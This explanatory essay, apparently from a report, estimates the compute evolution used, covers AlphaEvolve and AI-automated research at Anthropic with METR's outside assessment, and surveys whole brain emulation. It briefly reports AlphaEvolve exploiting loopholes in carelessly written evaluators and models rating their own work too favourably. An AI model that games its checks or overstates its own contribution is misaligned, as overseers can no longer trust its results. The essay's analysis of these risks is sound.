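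Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate to help forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. She thought the average ancestor over the whole period was a tiny creature much like a nematode worm. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at once, and she assumed that each one's nervous system does about 10,000 operations a second, which makes 10²⁵ in total. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

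10²⁵ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

This is about three thousand times lower than the result for simple neurons, but close to the corrected bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, the training took about 10²⁷ operations. By Cotra's figures, evolution performed that many operations every 100 seconds.

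| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, 2019 | About 10²³ |
| A training run on 100,000 processors, 2026 | About 10²⁷ |
| Evolution, Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, neurons lumped together | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

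Even the lowest estimate for evolution is 10¹⁴ times the 2026 figure. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that rate a 10¹⁴-fold gain would take 94 years. Training runs have grown much faster than that since 2019, partly because companies spent more on each one, but they can't multiply their spending indefinitely.

### Could engineers do it more cheaply?

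Most of evolution's work was wasted if we regard it as a search for intelligence. Much of it went into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal often left no more descendants than a duller one. Engineers could select for intelligence alone and set gradually harder tests. Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than a search needs, because their size depended on the available food and space.

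Shulman and Bostrom could not work out how much all this would save. They wrote that, for all anyone knew, it could be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. A saving of 10²⁵ would make the project easy on the computers of 2026, while 10⁵ would hardly help.

The estimate also leaves out the environment, which a programmer would have to simulate. Simulating a physically accurate world could take far more computing power than simulating the brains in it. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but they would have to live at normal speed, so important steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence, and expect that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would need less computing power. That seems reasonable, but nobody has yet evolved general intelligence in any environment, so they can't say how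 simple the environment could be.

Cotra treats 10⁴¹ as close to a ceiling. She estimated about a 90 per cent chance that this much computing or less would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar's whole training took less computing than a second of evolution, yet it could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. The systems of 2026 are stronger evidence, since they prove theorems after training equivalent to a couple of minutes of evolution. The comparison is too favourable to them, though, because they learned from text by people whose brains evolution had already produced.

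### Would people have noticed if intelligence were rare?

Both versions of the argument assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution's success on Earth, the only planet anyone has been able to study closely, is very weak evidence for this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered about the question would live on one of those planets and find that evolution had succeeded there. They would find the same if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome.

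If intelligence were that rare, a computer search would have to simulate a vast number of planets, and even 10⁴¹ operations would be far too few.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the filter. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. You would have a 100 per cent chance of being in the first ten rooms after heads and a 1 per cent chance after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for the outcome with more people. This favours tails by a hundred to one, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally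 likely.

Self-indication strongly supports the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were extremely rare, so extreme rarity becomes overwhelmingly improbable. But the same reasoning would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, and many people distrust a principle that settles a biological question with hardly any biological evidence. With self-sampling alone, human existence is not evidence either way, and one has to look for evidence unaffected by observation selection.

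### Octopuses, crows and timing

Shulman and Bostrom find such evidence in convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Every step toward human intelligence must have happened at least once among human ancestors, or humans wouldn't exist, but human existence didn't require those steps to happen again in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose lineage separated from that of humans about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks, and one called Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal can't have been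 extraordinarily hard, because it happened several times.

This answers only part of the objection. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom think nervous systems evolved only once, possibly by great luck. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. No other living species has reached the human level, which could mean the last stretch is very hard, although humans may just have got there first and driven out competing species. An octopus brain might also work in a way that could never be scaled up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can't be scaled up into a general reasoner.

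The timing of evolution provides a further check. Suppose intelligence required *n* unlikely steps, one after another, each of which would usually take longer than the Earth remains habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first *t* years of a habitable period of *T* years is:

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven such steps, intelligence would arrive this early on about a fifth of the successful planets. With a hundred, the share would be about three in ten billion. The evidence therefore allows a few very lucky steps, but not hundreds. Under the model, it is also likely that at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. This is encouraging for engineers, who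 don't need to reinvent cells or oxygen-breathing animals. But the argument assumes that the Earth will stay habitable until the Sun's expansion makes it uninhabitable.

### Evolution with a language model's help

Programmers have used evolutionary algorithms for decades, but random changes to a computer program nearly always break it. Google DeepMind got round this by having a language model suggest the changes. In its system AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores any attempt. The language model reads some of the best attempts so far and writes altered versions. The evaluator scores them, and the best join the pool for the next round.

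AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer for about three-quarters and improved on it for about a fifth. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues later tried it on 67 problems. It again matched most of the known results and beat several, but it also exploited loopholes when they had written the evaluator carelessly.

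Other researchers have applied the method to AI agents. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrote the software that a language model uses to edit code. Its success rate on a benchmark of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the language model stayed the same.

These systems need so few attempts because they begin with a language model that can already program, rather than rerunning evolution. They work only where someone can write an evaluator, and nobody knows how to write one for general intelligence. However, AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut the training time by about 1 per cent. Gemini was also the language model inside AlphaEvolve, so an AI slightly improved the process that produces its successors.

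### Good's explosion

Good expected that process to accelerate, with each machine designing a better one. He called this an "explosion" in 1959 and an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He also wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

His argument leaves out how fast the work gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Every step then takes three-quarters as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, the total is:

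1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 years

In theory, that gives an endless series of improvements in four years. Physical limits would stop it at some point, possibly well above the human level. But if each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, it also takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though the machines keep getting better.

The second case is plausible, because researchers tend to find the easier ideas first. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate as it had in the early 1970s. The opposite assumption also has some support, since an AI, unlike a trained person, can be copied.

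Another objection is that part of the work may not speed up at all. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the total speed-up is only about 3.6, and it can never exceed 5 however fast the AI becomes. For example, if programs write code in seconds but people still have to review it, the work can go no faster than the review. An explosion in Good's sense would require AI to take over practically all of the work.

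Experiments are harder to hand over to AI, because researchers test most ideas by training networks, which takes processors and time. Adding researchers doesn't add processors. Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself without human help, but according to The Decoder, computing power would still limit the pace. A cleverer AI might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how much that would help.

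Estimates of how much these limits matter vary widely. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos made its employees roughly four times as productive, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that uplift. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes both figures. Redwood guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would double progress, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. It also doubts that the fourfold gain was real. By its estimate, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace of progress.

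### How much of the research is AI doing?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. In June Epoch AI had published a scale for such ratings, which divides an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and scores each task from 0 to 5 according to how far AI automates it.

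A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss, but language models do not judge their own work impartially, as Epoch AI's office tests showed. The figure also measures AI's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. If AI makes routine experiments easier to run, the company will run more of them, and AI's share of the work will rise even if people still have all the important ideas.

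The 26 per cent figure also doesn't imply a large speed-up. If it measured the share of time people would otherwise have spent on the work, and Claude did its part instantly, the formula above would give 1/0.74, a gain of about 35 per cent. The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

Earlier evidence from Anthropic's staff was no more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey about model use that the company had cited in its February risk report, and found that the results were weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with them.

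Judgement may be the last part of research that AI takes over. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is progress in the area where Epoch AI found models weakest, although the researcher's judgement may not always have been right.

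### An outside estimate

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from an outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, and this conclusion led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward.

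Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR based the calculation on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models were included, the figure was only 1.4. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration would mean a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 on the main estimate, but about 1.3 on the estimate that includes every developer.

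A new type of model could also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models probably don't explain all of METR's result, because they appeared during the earlier period METR used for comparison. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at the company had seen "signs of life".

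Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The company's public account had been more reassuring than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

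Other companies have published too little for a comparable estimate. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have.

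## What would it take to scan a brain and run it on a computer?

Evolution has already produced general intelligence, so engineers could try to copy it instead of repeating evolution's search. Whole brain emulation means running a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for this, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and computing experts. They argued that engineers would need a full list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reviews progress since the roadmap, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

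### Simulation and emulation

A simulation of a brain produces the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference for any system with a state *x* that changes step by step. The next state depends on the present state and the input *I*, and the output *O* depends on the state:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

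One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the other system if its internal states also correspond one to one with the original's and change by the same rule *f*.

A language model trained on a woman's diary may write just as she does, but if a friend asks it about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday or report that she had forgotten it.

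No emulation could match a brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between two copies grow until the copies do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online edition of the report, set minimum requirements for calling a model a brain emulation:

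- It covers nearly all the neurons. For a "whole brain" they require at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume (an earlier text of the report had 90 per cent of the neurons).
- It follows an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them, down to single synapses.
- It distinguishes different types of cell.
- It represents each neuron at least as a single point that fires.
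- It runs in time steps short enough to capture the firing, which means milliseconds.

A model that meets these requirements could still be a bad copy. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* says a "biologically faithful" emulation also needs a virtual body, connections that grow and disappear, and the chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

### Recording and mapping a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom planned to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model and run it. The 2025 report adds a recording of the living brain before these steps, because a scan does not show how the neurons behave.

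| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A living animal | When its neurons fire, and in response to what |
| Preserve and slice | The brain after death | Sections tens of nanometres thick |
| Image | The sections | Millions of pictures |
| Trace | The pictures | Shapes of neurons and a list of synapses, with errors |
| Correct | The traced shapes | A connectome |
| Fit | The connectome and the recordings | A model with a value for every parameter |
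| Connect a body | The model and a virtual or robot body | Behaviour |
| Test | Data from the model and from real animals | A measure of how well they match |

Researchers can record neurons by inserting electrodes, which pick up each electrical pulse, or spike, from up to a few thousand cells. They can also engineer an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film them through a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse. But the films usually have between 1 and 30 frames a second, too few to separate the spikes, and tissue scatters light so strongly that the microscope can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Nobody has yet recorded every neuron of any animal's brain at once. In people, surgeons have used a fine probe during operations to record about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes.

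A complete recording of a human brain, at 200 measurements a second for each neuron, would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods record about 20 million a second, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. The 2025 report treats complete recordings of human brains as permanently out of reach, so a human emulation would have to be built without them.

Researchers can map a brain slowly because they work on dead tissue. They preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into sections, often 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are only about 50 nanometres wide. With a picture every 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 pictures, and a torn or missing section can make researchers lose track of it. Slicing also destroys the brain, so they can't repeat the scan if it missed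 something important.

An electron microscope then images each section. To follow axons and recognise synapses, it needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres across. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of them, and one of the fastest microscopes averages about 2 × 10⁸ a second:

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years

Twenty microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years, which is 80 microscope-years of work. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, puts the cost at around 100 billion dollars with current equipment.

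A newer method, expansion microscopy, might be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells and expands it to 16 to 24 times its original size in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can then resolve synapses, and dyes can mark particular proteins, most of which electron microscopes cannot distinguish. The leading version took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. The essay estimates that faster optics could reduce this to 16,000 years, but nobody has shown that such optics can work at the necessary resolution.

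The images also take up a lot of storage. At one byte per voxel, a mouse brain fills about half an exabyte (500,000 terabytes) and a human brain 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. One estimate put the world's total digital storage in 2025 at 16 zettabytes. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would bring a human brain down to roughly 10 exabytes, an amount that a few very large data centres could hold.

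Next, software lines up the pictures, and a neural network marks which voxels belong to the same cell. The network sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. People have to find and correct these mistakes, and E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, attributes more than 95 per cent of a mapping project's cost to this proofreading. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Experts then needed over three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the first release of the data included only 104 corrected cells.

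AI is speeding up proofreading. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, a system that judges whether a proposed neuron has a plausible shape. On high-quality images it let proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. E11 Bio wants to avoid most proofreading by giving each neuron a "barcode", its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match two pieces of a cell across a gap. Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give about 34 million combinations. Many human neurons would share a barcode, but their positions would usually tell them apart. Delivery is the harder problem, because the viruses that carry the barcodes into the brain still miss most of the cells. Brown, Farkas and colleagues still described proofreading as the step that limits the process in *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), and released more than 716,000 expert decisions for training AI to do it.

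### What a map would cost

The first connectome, of a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons, appeared in 1986 and cost about 16,500 dollars a neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about 100 dollars a neuron. At that price, a map of a human brain would cost:

86 billion neurons × 100 dollars = 8.6 trillion dollars

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
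|---|---|---|
| 16,500 dollars (first worm map) | 1.2 trillion dollars | 1,400 trillion dollars |
| 1,000 dollars (proofreading alone, rodents) | 70 billion dollars | 86 trillion dollars |
| 100 dollars (recent zebrafish work) | 7 billion dollars | 8.6 trillion dollars |
| 1 dollar | 70 million dollars | 86 billion dollars |
| 1 cent | 700,000 dollars | 860 million dollars |

Mammalian neurons currently cost more to trace than zebrafish neurons. They are larger and have more branches, and their thin axons extend further, so each cell crosses more sections and the software has more chances to make mistakes. Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. A proofreader can correct a fruit fly neuron in 20 to 30 minutes but may need 40 hours for a large neuron from a mouse's cortex. Even at 10 dollars an hour, that is 400 dollars of labour, and companies that offer the service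 charge 500 to 1,000. The average human neuron might cost less than these, because about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, which is only a tenth of the brain, so most of them must be small.

The project's short summary, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a cost of about 1 dollar a neuron by 2030. That would require the price to fall another hundredfold in about five years, after a 165-fold fall in the four decades after the worm project began to publish. One dollar buys six minutes of a proofreader's time at 10 dollars an hour, so the projection makes sense only if AI does nearly all the correcting. Schons assumes that it will, and still expects the first human map to cost about 100 billion dollars, mostly for microscopes, tissue and storage.

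### What the map leaves out

A finished connectome shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs to know what each neuron does with the signals it receives. The simplest model that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a voltage *u* that rises when current flows in and leaks back towards a resting level *E*:

τ × d*u*/d*t* = *E* − *u* + *R* × *I*(*t*)

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When *u* reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and the voltage drops to a reset level. The current into neuron *i* comes from all the neurons *j* that connect to it:

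*I*ᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ(*t* − *d*ᵢⱼ)

Each *s*ⱼ is the series of current pulses that neuron *j*'s spikes cause, *d*ᵢⱼ is the delay from *j* to *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, which is negative if *j* inhibits *i*.

| Parameter | Does the map supply it? |
|---|---|
| Which *w*ᵢⱼ are not zero | Yes |
| Size of each *w*ᵢⱼ | Partly, from the number and size of the synapses |
| Sign of each *w*ᵢⱼ | Often, from the type of cell or from protein labels |
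| Delay *d*ᵢⱼ | Partly, from the length of the axon |
| *R* and τ | Partly: the cell's shape limits them, but they also depend on proteins in its membrane |
| *E*, θ and the reset level | No |

The missing values matter a great deal. Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and then resets to −70. Its time constant is 20 milliseconds, and its input is strong enough to raise the voltage by 30 millivolts if it never fired. It then reaches the threshold after:

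20 × ln(30 ÷ (30 − 20)) = 22 milliseconds

It therefore fires about 45 times a second. Another neuron with the same connections and input, but only 60 per cent of the resistance, would never fire, because its voltage would rise by 18 millivolts, 2 short of the threshold. The two cells could look alike on a wiring map.

Synapse strength is the most hopeful case. Researchers measured electrical signals in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. For most other values, modellers adjust the numbers until the model fires like the recorded neurons. The scarcity of recordings matters most here, because many sets of values can fit the same data. For example, if two neurons always fire together just before a third, a recording cannot show which of them sets it off. Researchers can find out by using light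 to make one genetically modified cell fire alone, but they cannot do this in a living human brain.

For large brains, the 2025 report proposes learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using that relationship to fill in the missing values for mammals. Schons calls the plan speculative. It would work only if a rule learned from fish or flies also held for human cells, which nobody can check in the same way. The worm gives reason for caution, since researchers have had its map for 40 years and still cannot reproduce its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, takes this as evidence that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information.

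### Which details matter

The integrate-and-fire neuron might be too simple to copy a brain, however good the data. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, such as integrate-and-fire neurons. Level 5 adds the currents through each part of a cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals. The list continues through proteins and single molecules to quantum effects at level 11.

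Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some level the finer details stop making a difference. Computers have this property, so a program that emulates an old games console only has to keep track of ones and zeros and can ignore the electrons in the circuits. Turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence. In an informal poll at their workshop, most people guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Nearly twenty years later, Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain mapping at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that there was still no consensus on what "good enough" means.

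The 2025 report lists several features of the brain that an emulation may need to include. Some neurons have direct electrical links, called gap junctions, that are about 2 nanometres wide, too small for the usual scans. Glia, which are brain cells other than neurons, may affect how neurons signal. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond, and most models leave them out.

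Learning may be the hardest part to get right. Most existing models have fixed connection strengths, so they could not form lasting memories. The 2026 essay argues that moment-to-moment firing is probably robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules for how synapses change seem more delicate, because a common sedative or a lost night's sleep can impair memory. Those rules are also hard to study. Imaging all the synapses in a brain destroys it, so nobody can compare the same brain before and after a week of learning.

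### A body and a test

An emulated brain would need a body to supply its senses and carry out its movements. Engineers can connect the model to a robot, or to a body simulated with physics software that roboticists already have, and translate sensor readings into neural spikes and spikes into movement. It is unclear how closely this body would have to match the original. People tune their movements to the length and weight of their own limbs, and their hormones affect their mood, which suggests that a generic body would not be enough. But people who lose a limb or receive an artificial cochlea keep their memories and personality, and an emulation that could learn might adapt to a new body in the same way.

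Researchers also need a way to tell whether the copy is good. One benchmark, ZAPBench, gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and scores its prediction of the next thirty seconds. A model could do well on this by spotting statistical patterns, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation. Other neuroscientists have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal has to behave like the real one (an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams), but that test has the same weakness. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a more revealing check, which is to train an animal to do something, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation remembers the training, which an emulation of an untrained brain should not.

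### The computer

The hardware is closer to ready than the data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a human brain, they estimate 1 to 3 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) and about 10¹⁹ operations a second. That speed is 10,000 times Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for doing what a brain does by any method. Modeling neurons in more detail could raise the required speed much further.

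Memory is the tighter limit. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, which would take up 1.7 petabytes at ten bytes each. Storing 1 to 3 petabytes would require 12,500 to 37,500 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. According to the 2025 report, the AI company xAI had already assembled a cluster of 100,000 processors, so a company of that size could run a simple model of this kind if the necessary brain data were available.

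The processors would also spend much of their time waiting for one another. A typical program updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second, and a spike on one processor may have to reach neurons on thousands of others. When researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 processors, the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain, mainly because of these delays. It was more a test of hardware than an emulation, since the team had estimated the wiring from MRI scans far too coarse to show single cells.

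The peak speed of processors has tripled every two years, while the speed of the links between them has grown only 1.4-fold, so faster chips alone will not fix this. At those rates, processors become about 59,000 times faster over twenty years, and the links 29 times faster. Programmers can reduce the traffic by computing only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the human cortex often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so this could cut computation by a factor of a hundred or more, though the synapses would still take up the same memory.

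### How long it might take

Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva, could arrive in three to eight years, for about 100 million dollars. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic, and says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, also puts a human emulation a few decades away.

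Experts disagree even about how long the next large step, mapping a mouse brain, will take. Schons sees a way to do it in about five years for 100 million dollars, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER, while the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up the tracing, because fixing, expanding and staining tissue takes time. The 2026 essay estimates that even with a superintelligent AI in charge and billions of dollars to spend, emulating a human brain would take at least six months and probably more than a year.

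Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will provide enough. The emulation would have a human type of brain but not any particular person's memories.

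## What have simulated worm, fly and mouse brains shown?

Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, even a worm's. Researchers have simulated nervous systems ranging from 302 neurons to 86 billion. The largest simulations have mainly served as tests of supercomputers. The most informative, a simple model of a fruit fly's brain, correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts. In March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fly, and two weeks later neuroscientists made a simulated fly walk using a worm's neural wiring.

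### The worm

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the first connectome, a wiring map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The hermaphrodite, the more studied sex, has only 302 neurons. Yet no emulation followed within a few years, which suggests that a wiring map is not enough to build one.

The worm's wiring map was not enough to simulate its nervous system, partly because it leaves out many of the values a model needs, including whether each connection excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons also change voltage gradually instead of firing spikes, so the usual spiking models fit them badly. The neurons affect one another through chemicals that spread outside the synapses, too, and no wiring map shows these. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings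 of how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system, which the wiring alone predicted poorly.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm cell by cell. Its programmers built a detailed physical model of the body and a separate model of the nervous system. The body could crawl and swim when they sent its muscles a ready-made wave of contractions, but a real worm's nervous system produces that wave itself. In 2014 one of the founders, Timothy Busbice, connected a simple program based on the worm's wiring to a Lego robot, which backed away from obstacles. Busbice had to decide how signals meant for muscles would turn the robot's wheels.

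A later model, BAAIWorm, joins the parts better. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), it connects a detailed simulation of the circuit between the worm's senses and muscles to a virtual body, whose movements change what the worm senses next. The model still covers only that one circuit. Davy Deng, the doctoral student who doubts that a wiring diagram contains enough information, told the McGovern Institute that a small worm is nevertheless the most promising place to start, because researchers can collect many kinds of data from the same nervous system.

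### Markram's promise and the rodent brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, was much more ambitious. In July 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain, and that "we can do it in 10 years". His Blue Brain Project had been simulating rat cortex since 2005. In 2015 it published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of tissue. A human brain has nearly three million times as many.

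By then Markram was also leading the Human Brain Project, which the European Union had chosen in 2013 for ten years of funding. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of it the following year, and his successors concentrated on brain atlases, databases and shared computing tools. The project ended in 2023, having spent about 600 million euros without producing a simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

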